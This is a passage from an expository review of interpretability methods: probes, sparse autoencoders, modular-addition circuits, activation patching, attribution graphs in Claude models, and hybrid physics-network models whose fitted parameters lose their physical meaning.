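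Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a board, and a counter moves to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. Anyone can follow every step, but when Schelling introduced the model, it showed only how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences. Years later, researchers found limited evidence that such preferences do contribute to segregation in real populations. People could then use the model to explain real segregation, even though it had not become any simpler.

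Sullivan also argues that hidden details are often harmless. A computer can calculate factorials in more than one way, and a climate scientist whose model uses factorials doesn't need to know which method it uses. Deep networks are a harder case because, unlike with Schelling's model, the user doesn't know the main rule. In later work, Sullivan describes opacity as largely a problem of connecting the model to its target, and emphasizes the higher-level features the model relies on more than its inner details. On that account, someone who wants to learn from a network has good reason to look for those features.

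Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks the comparison with Schelling's model is misleading because machine-learning models are already grounded in data, but people don't know the causal mechanism behind the dependencies they discover. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty" and classes the models as phenomenological, meaning that they offer empirical explanations. This view is compatible with learning a great deal from a network's features, but a scientist who found a new dependency this way would still have to work out what produces it.

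### Concepts as directions

The activations in one layer of a network form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Most methods for finding features assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, the strength of the concept in a given input is

v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

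where d is the number of neurons. A linear probe finds v from labelled examples, such as the activations for sentences in French and for sentences in other languages. An even simpler method is to subtract the average activations for the second group from the average for the first.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, call linearity a strong assumption but say a surprising amount of evidence supports it, since linear probes have recovered complex concepts from networks in several fields. A method that assumes linearity would miss a concept that the network encodes in some other way. They also cite research in which different sets of examples for the same concept led to inconsistent conclusions about it.

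A more basic limitation of probes is that they can't discover a concept their user hadn't thought of, because someone has to name the concept and collect examples of it before training the probe.

### More features than dimensions

The obvious way to search without a list of concepts is to check what activates each neuron, but this often fails because a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is the *superposition* hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

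A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but when d is in the thousands, it has room for vastly more that are nearly so. If each feature is absent from most inputs, the network can give every feature its own direction despite the slight overlaps. The activations for any one input are then a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each neuron is one coordinate of that sum, so it responds to every feature whose direction has a sizeable component along it.

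Two neurons are enough to show the idea. Suppose that a layer represents three features with these directions:

- French: (1, 0)
- legal language: (0, 1)
- cooking: (−0.6, −0.8)

The first neuron's activation rises with French and falls with cooking, so the neuron is hard to interpret on its own, even though each of the three directions has a clear meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. It is a small network that researchers train separately, after the main model is finished. Its encoder turns the activations h into a long list of feature values f, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

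f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_e and W_d are tables of weights, and b_e and b_d are lists of constants. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and together the columns make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

where n is the size of the dictionary. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature values above zero, so that few features are active at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers usually hold every direction at length one. Otherwise training could evade the penalty by making the values in f smaller and the directions longer.

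Suppose that training has found the three directions above, that the encoder uses the same directions as its weights, and that the constants are zero. A French text with no legal language or cooking in it gives h = (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, 0 and −1.2, and ReLU turns these into f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which is exactly h. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2. The feature values (2.6, 0.8, 1) would also rebuild h exactly, because

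2.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) + 1 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (2, 0)

but the penalty would then be 0.44. The penalty is what makes the one-feature description win.

A French recipe is harder to encode accurately. If the French and cooking features are both present at strength 2, then h = (0.8, −1.6). The encoder gives f = (0.8, 0, 0.8), which picks out the right two features but puts their strengths far too low, and the squared error is 1.152. The two features overlap heavily here because there are only two dimensions. In a real layer the overlaps can be much smaller, but errors of this kind don't disappear.

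The training procedure rewards a dictionary that rebuilds the activations from few features at a time. The loss does not measure whether these are the features the network uses or whether people can understand them, so expecting either is an assumption. The researcher also chooses λ and the size of the dictionary, and two training runs with the same choices can still produce different features.

### How features get their labels

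A dictionary may have millions of features, all unlabeled. To label one, researchers run the main model on a large collection of text and save the passages in which that feature was most active. A person or another language model then reads the passages and proposes a label, such as "names of rivers".

Researchers score the label by giving it to a judge, usually also a language model, along with some fresh passages, and asking the judge to predict which passages activate the feature. Suppose the feature is active in 10 of 20 passages, and the judge picks 12 and is right about 9. The judge has found 90% of the active passages, but a quarter of its picks were wrong. The label may be too broad, as it would be if it were "rivers" and the feature responded only to European rivers. In another version, the judge predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each word, and the score is the correlation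 between the predicted and true values.

Labels written from a feature's strongest examples can be wrong for its weaker ones. A feature labeled "rivers", for instance, may respond weakly to many passages that have nothing to do with rivers. A high interpretability score also means little unless it is compared with the score from the same procedure on a network with random weights.

Even a perfect score shows only that the label correctly describes when the feature is active, which is an empirical explanation of the feature. Like a probe's success, the score doesn't show whether later layers use the feature or what they use it for.

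### Nuclear physics in a network's activations

Sparse autoencoders are only one way to look for learned features. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) used an older and simpler tool to test whether a network trained on data from 3,363 atomic nuclei had learned concepts that physicists would recognise. The network took the numbers of protons (Z) and neutrons (N) in a nucleus and predicted up to ten quantities, including the binding energy that holds the nucleus together. It treated each number as an arbitrary symbol with its own learned list of values, so nothing in the input indicated that 21 comes after 20.

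Physicists already had a good approximate formula for the binding energy:

E = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z)

Here A is N + Z, and the constants come from fitting data. The first term, the volume term, grows with the size of the nucleus. The fourth, the asymmetry term, lowers the energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ. The last depends on whether N and Z are even or odd, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs.

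Kitouni and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Along the first few directions, the values learned for successive numbers formed a helix, and even proton numbers lay apart from odd ones. A network trained on energies calculated from the formula produced a similar spiral. Principal component analysis can create wave-like patterns from data that contain none, so they checked whether the network depended on these directions. The network kept most of its accuracy when they set all but a few components to zero. They also fitted a helix to the points and changed its shape. Lengthening it shifted the predictions by a constant, much as the volume term does, and widening it had an effect they think corresponds to the asymmetry term.

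Kitouni and colleagues trained networks on between 10% and 90% of the data. All of the networks fitted their training data closely, but those that ordered the numbers better and separated even from odd more clearly tended to do better on held-out nuclei.

The team then compared the principal components of the last hidden layer with terms from nuclear theory. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. One component matched the volume term and another matched the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern that the formula doesn't predict. It resembled a correction from the shell model, a later theory in which certain "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons have a special role.

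The match to the magic numbers is stronger evidence than the match to the volume term, because almost any quantity that rises with N and Z will resemble the volume term, but few would produce steps at the magic numbers. Duede's objection to reading chemistry into a network's layers applies to these matches, since a resemblance doesn't show how the network uses either pattern. The objection is weaker for the helix, because altering the helix changed the predictions roughly as the theory suggests.

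The comparison could only find terms that physicists already had. To look for something new, Kitouni and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the hidden features and found a formula that predicted binding energy more accurately than the standard one. Running symbolic regression directly on the data gave a worse result, which suggests that the network had broken the problem into easier pieces. But the new formula was harder to interpret than the old one, and nobody has yet turned it into a physical idea.

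### Teaching a network's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't have. They studied AlphaZero, a program that became stronger at chess than any human by playing only against itself. To choose a move, it uses a neural network to evaluate positions and a search procedure to explore possible continuations.

They looked for concepts that lead to a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves. For each concept, they searched for directions in the network's activations that satisfied constraints drawn from AlphaZero's play, then chose the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute size. This pushes most entries to zero, as in a sparse autoencoder.

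The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty and teachability. To test novelty, they compared the activations from AlphaZero's games with those from human games and kept concepts containing information that the human games lacked. To test teachability, they checked whether another AI agent with no prior knowledge of a concept could learn and use it. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture with the rook on the kingside, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to prepare to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

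Four of the world's leading grandmasters attempted puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of each concept, and then took another test. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. Schut and colleagues think the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess.

The grandmasters learned these concepts from examples, without anyone having to name them, so the study avoids the weaknesses of automatic labels. It is also the most direct support for the claim that a learned representation can contain knowledge that people don't yet have but can use. The evidence is thin, though, because the study had only four players and compared each with their own earlier performance. Some of the improvement may have come from greater familiarity with AlphaZero's style rather than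 from the particular concepts.

### Unspoken words in a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, gives each token (a word or a piece of one) in the model's vocabulary its own direction, so every direction has a label from the start.

To find the directions, the researchers calculated how a tiny change to one layer's activations would change the final layer, at the same point in the text and at every later point. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the weights the model normally uses to choose its output, gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers call the method the Jacobian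 lens because this kind of table is called a Jacobian.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, changing nothing else, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

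They also tested whether one direction would work for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst.

These experiments go well beyond labelling, because they show that changing a named direction can change the answer in the way its name suggests. But in one case from the same study, an accurate label was a poor guide to how the model used the representation. The model was given a Spanish passage and one of several tasks, and "Spanish" appeared among the top-scoring tokens about equally often in all of them. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the passage as French and,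 when asked for a famous author in its language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages. Someone who saw only the label might reasonably have assumed that it explained why the model was writing in Spanish.

The method also leaves most of the activity in each layer unlabelled. At any moment only about 25 of the token directions are meaningfully active, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The unlabelled activity can include information the model uses. In one experiment, the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width and broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But no numbers appeared among the top-scoring tokens, and altering the number directions did not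 move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same alteration changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

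## The case for recovering the network's own mechanism

A language model that breaks its lines in the right place must be computing their length somehow, even if nobody can find a label for the length in its activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know how it does this. They think training leaves a procedure in a network's weights, and that people can recover it and describe its parts and the causal steps among them, much as a physicist describes the block on the spring with a mass, a stiffness and an equation of motion. Unlike the physicist, who chose those quantities, the researchers have to find out which quantities the network uses.

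The idea is older than its name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects today's work with research from the 1990s that extracted finite-state automata (machines that move between a fixed set of states) from recurrent neural networks.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect such a procedure. A network that answers correctly on inputs that weren't in its training data must have learned a regularity in the data, which must have left some structure inside the network. They accept that networks also memorise some answers and sometimes rely on faulty rules of thumb, so the structure won't always be worth much.

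### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation covers only the network, not the product built around it. Reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes before its answer does not count, because that is studying the whole product.

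An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine someone explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation is causal but not ontic, because there is no aether. In a network, the existence of the features is in doubt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from Jacqueline Harding for whether a pattern of activations represents a property, such as a text being in French. The activations must carry information about the property, so that a probe can predict it from them. The network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property. For example, patching in activations from a French text should make the network more likely to treat an English text as French.

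A *causal-mechanistic* explanation gives every step from cause to effect. Saying that a cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten is true but leaves out the steps. Citing a correlation, a purpose ("the heart exists to pump blood") or a general law ("metals expand when heated") is not enough either. A causal-mechanistic explanation of why heated metal expands would describe its atoms vibrating harder and moving further apart.

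An explanation is *falsifiable* if an experiment could show it to be wrong. "This neuron is involved in grammar" is barely falsifiable because it rules out almost nothing. A more specific claim is "Without this neuron, the model will put singular verbs after plural subjects," which we can test by deleting the neuron and checking the model's verbs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge an explanation's faithfulness by how closely the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations.

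The causal-mechanistic condition comes from philosophers who study biology and neuroscience. Rabiza (2024) applies their account to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). On this account, a mechanism consists of entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. Scientists discover a mechanism by breaking the phenomenon into simpler functions (decomposition) and assigning each function to a part of the system (localisation). They may then try to build a working model from the parts they have identified (recomposition).

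Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate all three with InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons in it that respond to curves and traced their connections back to the input. Early neurons detect short edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and still later ones combine those into full curves. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. To check whether the neurons were responding only to a few particular curved objects, the team tested them with artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference. One of the team then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same steps, and its responses closely resembled those of the original.

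Rabiza considers whether a neural network is a mechanism. Strict versions of the philosophical account require an explanation to include every relevant physical detail, but a network is an abstract specification that many different computers could run. Rabiza answers that explanations of networks are "mechanism sketches", which deliberately leave out the hardware. That seems right for most purposes, but it means "without gaps" can apply only to the network's arithmetic.

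### Addition on a circle

The best-known complete example is a network that adds modulo a prime number p, which means it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add modulo 113. It had one attention layer followed by a layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, as did the network that Kitouni and colleagues trained on atomic nuclei.

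Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. For a given whole number k, called the frequency, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. If k is 1, this spaces the numbers evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so taking the remainder needs no separate step.

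The network obtains the cosine and sine of the combined angle from two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention layer and the neurons compute these products approximately. A third identity then gives a score to each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

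For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants. The network can store them in its final weights, so this step needs only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. The network does all this for several frequencies at once and adds the results, so the total score of c is approximately

S(c) = sum over k of α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where each α_k is a positive constant.

This score peaks at the right answer because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. That requires p to divide k(a + b − c). Since p is prime and k is a positive number smaller than p, p must divide a + b − c. Only one c between 0 and p − 1 satisfies this, the right answer. Every wave in the sum peaks there, so the sum does too.

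A single frequency would rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin. With p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and two wrong answers always score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Adding frequencies widens the gap because each one gives high scores to different wrong answers. The table shows this for 5 + 4 modulo 7, with equal weights.

| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
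|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers about 2.6.

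### The evidence in the weights

Any correct method of addition would give the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues couldn't identify the network's method from its outputs alone. They started with the table of values that the network stores for the 113 numbers and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and the later layers made significant use of only five of those.

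Next they examined the weights that lead from the neurons to the scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights to within 0.55% of their overall size.

The identities also predict how the neurons should combine a and b. In the formula for cos(w(a + b)), the two products have equal and opposite coefficients. Along the corresponding direction for k = 14, the neurons' activity was close to

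44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

This is much more specific evidence than the presence of waves, because we would have no reason to expect these coefficients in a network that used the same waves for another purpose. Across all ten directions, the identities accounted for more than 90% of the variation. Most neurons also depended largely on one frequency each. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of that frequency explained over 85% of the variation.

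Nanda and colleagues then tested the account with ablations. They measured the loss, a penalty that is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the neurons' activity along the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
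| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the neurons' activity along the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than guessing. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores also made the network significantly worse, but deleting any other frequency did not. In two of the tests, the simplified network did better than the original. Similarly, the formula that Lemos and colleagues recovered from planetary motions predicted orbits better than the network it came from.

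The recovered mechanism also helped to explain grokking, in which networks like this one quickly memorise their training examples but fail on new ones until, much later, they suddenly start to succeed. Knowing which five frequencies mattered, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only those frequencies, and how badly it did without them. Over the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the circular procedure for addition, but test scores alone would not have revealed this because performance on new examples barely changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised.

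This result comes closer than any other to recovering an explicit physical parameterisation from a learned model. It has named quantities (the angles), equations that relate them and a few constants to fit, and people can check each against the weights. But, as *From Observation to Insight* (2026) notes of interpretability in general, it describes the model and not the world. Adding the numbers and taking the remainder produces the training answers without any circles or cosines.

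### Finding the right coordinates

Nanda and colleagues could read the network's procedure for modular addition only after rewriting its weights as combinations of waves. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication found that networks used every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to an unsuitable choice of coordinates, the ordinary Fourier transform, which suits addition but not multiplication.

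Relabelling the numbers solves this. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except zero, so each of these numbers can be labelled by its exponent, called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their exponents. For 2 and 6, the exponents are 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. This is correct because 2 times 6 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When the analysis uses a Fourier transform suited to this relabelling, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clear groups. The network turns multiplication into addition and then, as before, adds by rotating. Its weights were the same in both analyses, so a network that looks uninterpretable may only need to be analysed in different coordinates.

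*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of frequencies in networks trained on modular addition varies with the architecture, and that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms.

### Circuits and activation patching

Nobody can analyse every weight of a large language model by hand, so researchers pick one behaviour and look for the circuit responsible. Their main tool is activation patching. Suppose they want to know where a model looks up the location of a landmark. They give it two prompts, one asking for the city of the Eiffel Tower and the other for the city of the Colosseum, and subtract the model's score for "Rome" from its score for "Paris". Say the difference is 4 for the first prompt and −3 for the second. They run the second prompt again, but replace the output of one component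 with its output from the first. If the difference rises to 2.6, the patch has recovered

(2.6 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 80%

of the gap. They repeat this for every component, then for the connections between the important ones. To test the resulting circuit, they can replace the activations outside it with ones from unrelated prompts and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Researchers have developed benchmarks to compare such methods, but two circuits with different parts can pass the same test.

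Patching in the other direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, tests whether the model needs a component's normal output. If the patch destroys the right answer, the model needed something that the component normally supplies. If the answer survives, the component may still matter, because another part of the network can sometimes do the same job.

### Causal abstraction

Patching shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. To find that out, researchers need a hypothesis about the procedure and a way to compare it with the network step by step. A simple causal model is a *causal abstraction* of a network if each variable in the model corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable.

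Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and returns (a + b) × c. It might compute the sum S = a + b and then multiply by c, or it might compute a × c and b × c and add the results. Both methods give the same answers. Now suppose a researcher thinks the network uses the first method and that a certain group of neurons holds S.

The test is an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on the numbers 4, 1 and 2 and records the activations of those neurons. If the hypothesis is right, they hold S = 5. The researcher then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, for which the ordinary answer is 9, but swaps in the recorded activations. The network should now return 5 × 3 = 15. Other possibilities predict other results:

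| What the neurons hold | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum a + b | 15 |
| Only a | 18 |
| Only b | 6 |
| The final answer | 10 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching in which the hypothesis predicts the exact output, which makes the explanation falsifiable in practice. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report how often the prediction holds. If it holds for 90% of the pairs, the simple model is a good approximation on inputs of that kind, but the network is doing something else in the other 10%. Researchers also have to supply the hypothesis and say where in the network each variable is, which is much harder for a task like writing a paragraph than for multiplying three numbers.

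### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The components in a patching experiment are often too coarse, since one layer of a language model can contribute to thousands of unrelated behaviours. Sparse autoencoders break a layer's activations into finer features, but don't show how the network computes one feature from others. A *transcoder* is a related tool that imitates a layer of neurons:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

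ŷ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the layer's input. A transcoder is trained to make ŷ match the layer's output, rather than to rebuild x as a sparse autoencoder would. Training again includes a penalty that keeps most of the features in f at zero, so the transcoder replaces the layer's computation with one that passes through a few features at a time.

Researchers can then calculate how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer. If feature i has the value f_i and writes along the direction d_i, and feature j reads along the direction e_j, the direct contribution is

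f_i × (d_i · e_j)

With f_i = 3 and d_i · e_j = 0.5, feature i adds 1.5 to the input of feature j. To calculate contributions this way, researchers hold some other parts of the calculation fixed at their values for the prompt, including how strongly each attention head attends to each word. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions for one prompt, from the words of the input through the features to the predicted next word. It also includes error terms for what the transcoders failed to reproduce. Researchers remove the weakest contributions and group similar features to make the graph readable.

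Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves when they had understood a prompt, so the quarter isn't comparable to the percentages from the addition network.

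### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders explain a layer by training a substitute for it, and the substitute may work differently from the original. Some researchers try to avoid this by splitting the network's own weights into parts. They write a table of weights W as a sum

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_n

where each part P is itself a simple table of weights. Training adjusts the parts so that they add up to the original and so that, for any one input, the network needs as few of them as possible. Removing the unneeded parts should then leave the output unchanged.

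Suppose W multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 2. One part can do the first multiplication and another the second. On an input of (1, 0), the second part contributes nothing, so the researcher can delete it without affecting the result. In a large network, researchers hope that each part will perform one recognisable step on many different inputs. The parts would then describe a mechanism that persists across prompts, which an attribution graph for a single prompt doesn't do. But the preference for using few parts at a time is the researcher's assumption, as it is with a dictionary of features.

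### Objections from inside and nearby

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. A single procedure solved that task, whereas larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder ones. Kästner and Crook respond to the general worry about size by arguing that researchers don't have to explain every parameter, because the same patterns recur across a network, as the families of curve detectors do, and findings about one model may carry over to others. They also think that partial understanding has practical value, and give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this error, but it became easy to explain and predict once researchers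 found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that any method can find explanations free of human assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that features are sparse and correspond to directions. How precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose, since errors that are acceptable for roughly steering a model would be unacceptable in a safety guarantee. They also warn that someone with a complete account of a network may still understand little about a product in which several networks and tools interact.

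They also point out a deeper assumption, that models don't depend on many concepts that people can't grasp even with help. They call these alien concepts, and if there were many of them, the field could not succeed. They conjecture that people can understand everything important in a model, or at least most of it, but they offer no argument for this and ask others to prove or refute it. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because scientists have often invented concepts for unfamiliar things. The fact that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero gives their view some support, although the researchers deliberately selected concepts that could be taught.

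Barez and colleagues, who survey the field's use in AI safety, say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that matter most. Some critics consider the whole programme misguided.

An outside assessment came in April 2026 from researchers who want a mathematical theory of how networks learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, say that mechanistic interpretability "remains largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical laws. They regard this as natural, because the meanings of features are hard to express mathematically, and they expect the two fields to help each other as physics and biology do. They list four assumptions that the theory should make precise and, where necessary, challenge:

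- features correspond to directions in the activations
- researchers can locate features and circuits in particular parts of the network
- each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs
- complex computations are built from simpler, modular ones

The addition network fits three of these assumptions well. Its cosines and sines are directions, most of its neurons each use a single frequency, and it builds its answer from simple steps. But it uses all five frequencies for every sum, so the third assumption fails in the network whose mechanism people understand best.

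## Do named parameters keep their meaning after training?

An equation fixes what a parameter does inside a model, but people who favour named parameters usually also want the fitted k in the spring equation to equal the actual spring's stiffness, so that an engineer can use it to order a replacement. If the equation is complete and the experiment is informative, the engineer can often trust the value. In a hybrid model, a flexible network models part of the system's behaviour alongside the equation, so the fitted k can be wrong even with perfect data.

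### A spring and a weight

Suppose an arm hangs from a pivot with a weight at its free end, and a coiled spring at the pivot pulls it back towards the vertical. Let x be the arm's angle from the vertical in radians, and y the torque needed to hold it there. In suitable units,

y = 3x + sin x

The spring accounts for 3x, and gravity acting on the weight accounts for sin x. An engineer who has an equation for the spring but not for the weight builds the hybrid model

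y = θx + g(x)

where g is a flexible network, and calls θ the "spring stiffness".

Training could find θ = 3 and g(x) = sin x, or equally θ = 1 and g(x) = 2x + sin x, because θx + g(x) equals 3x + sin x in both cases. Any θ fits perfectly if the network learns (3 − θ)x + sin x, so more data of the same kind won't narrow the choice. The block's mass was ambiguous because free motion doesn't depend on it separately, whereas here the engineer created the ambiguity by adding the network.

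A common remedy is to prefer the smallest g that fits. De Groote and colleagues used a penalty of this kind when they split the force on their crank into two parts. If the angles are spread evenly from −π/2 to π/2, the average of g² is smallest when

θ = 3 + (average of x sin x) / (average of x²) = 3 + 24/π³ ≈ 3.77

| θ | What the network learns | Average of g² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x + sin x | 6.34 |
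| 3 (the true stiffness) | sin x | 0.50 |
| 3.77 | sin x − 0.77x | 0.007 |

All three rows fit the data perfectly. The penalty selects a single stiffness, but it is 26% too high. Over this range sin x is close to a straight line, and the penalty causes the linear part to be attributed to the spring. Fitting a line to the data without the network would also have given 3.77. The network therefore improves the torque prediction but not the stiffness estimate.

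The penalty would give exactly 3 if the missing term were cos x, because cos x has no overall slope on this range. Using the penalty therefore means assuming that the unknown part of the system doesn't resemble the known part, which is hard to justify without knowing what the unknown part is.

A good fit doesn't test the hypothesis that θ is the spring's stiffness. An easy check is to vary how far the engineer turns the arm. The same method gives 3.30 when the arm turns all the way round, from −π to π, and almost 4 for swings of a few degrees. The spring's stiffness doesn't depend on how far the arm turns, so this difference is a warning sign that θ may not be the stiffness. A better test is to take off the weight and measure again.

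### A hospital X-ray machine

Kon, de Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System*, encountered this problem on a real machine. A motor turns an arm that carries an X-ray source and detector around the patient. Their physical equation includes the arm's mass, inertia, damping and centre of mass, and predicts the voltage the motor needs. A network with two layers of 30 neurons adds a correction for friction and the pull of the cables, which are hard to model.

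The hybrid was trained twice, once for fit alone and once with a penalty on any part of the network's output that the physical equation could have produced. The typical error was about the same, 0.046 volts without the penalty and 0.038 with it, but the network's contribution fell from 1.410 volts to 0.325 with the penalty. Without the penalty, the network was producing output that the equation could have produced, so the equation's parameters no longer described the arm.

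The penalty gave Kon and colleagues the physical part they wanted, one that engineers could use as a baseline. The penalised hybrid also had an average error of 0.020 degrees in the arm's position, compared with 0.095 for the physical equation alone. But the fitted mass may not be the arm's mass because, as with the spring and the weight, the named parameters will include the effect of any cable force that resembles inertia or damping. Kon and colleagues did not compare those parameters with separate measurements.

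### Looking for flat minima

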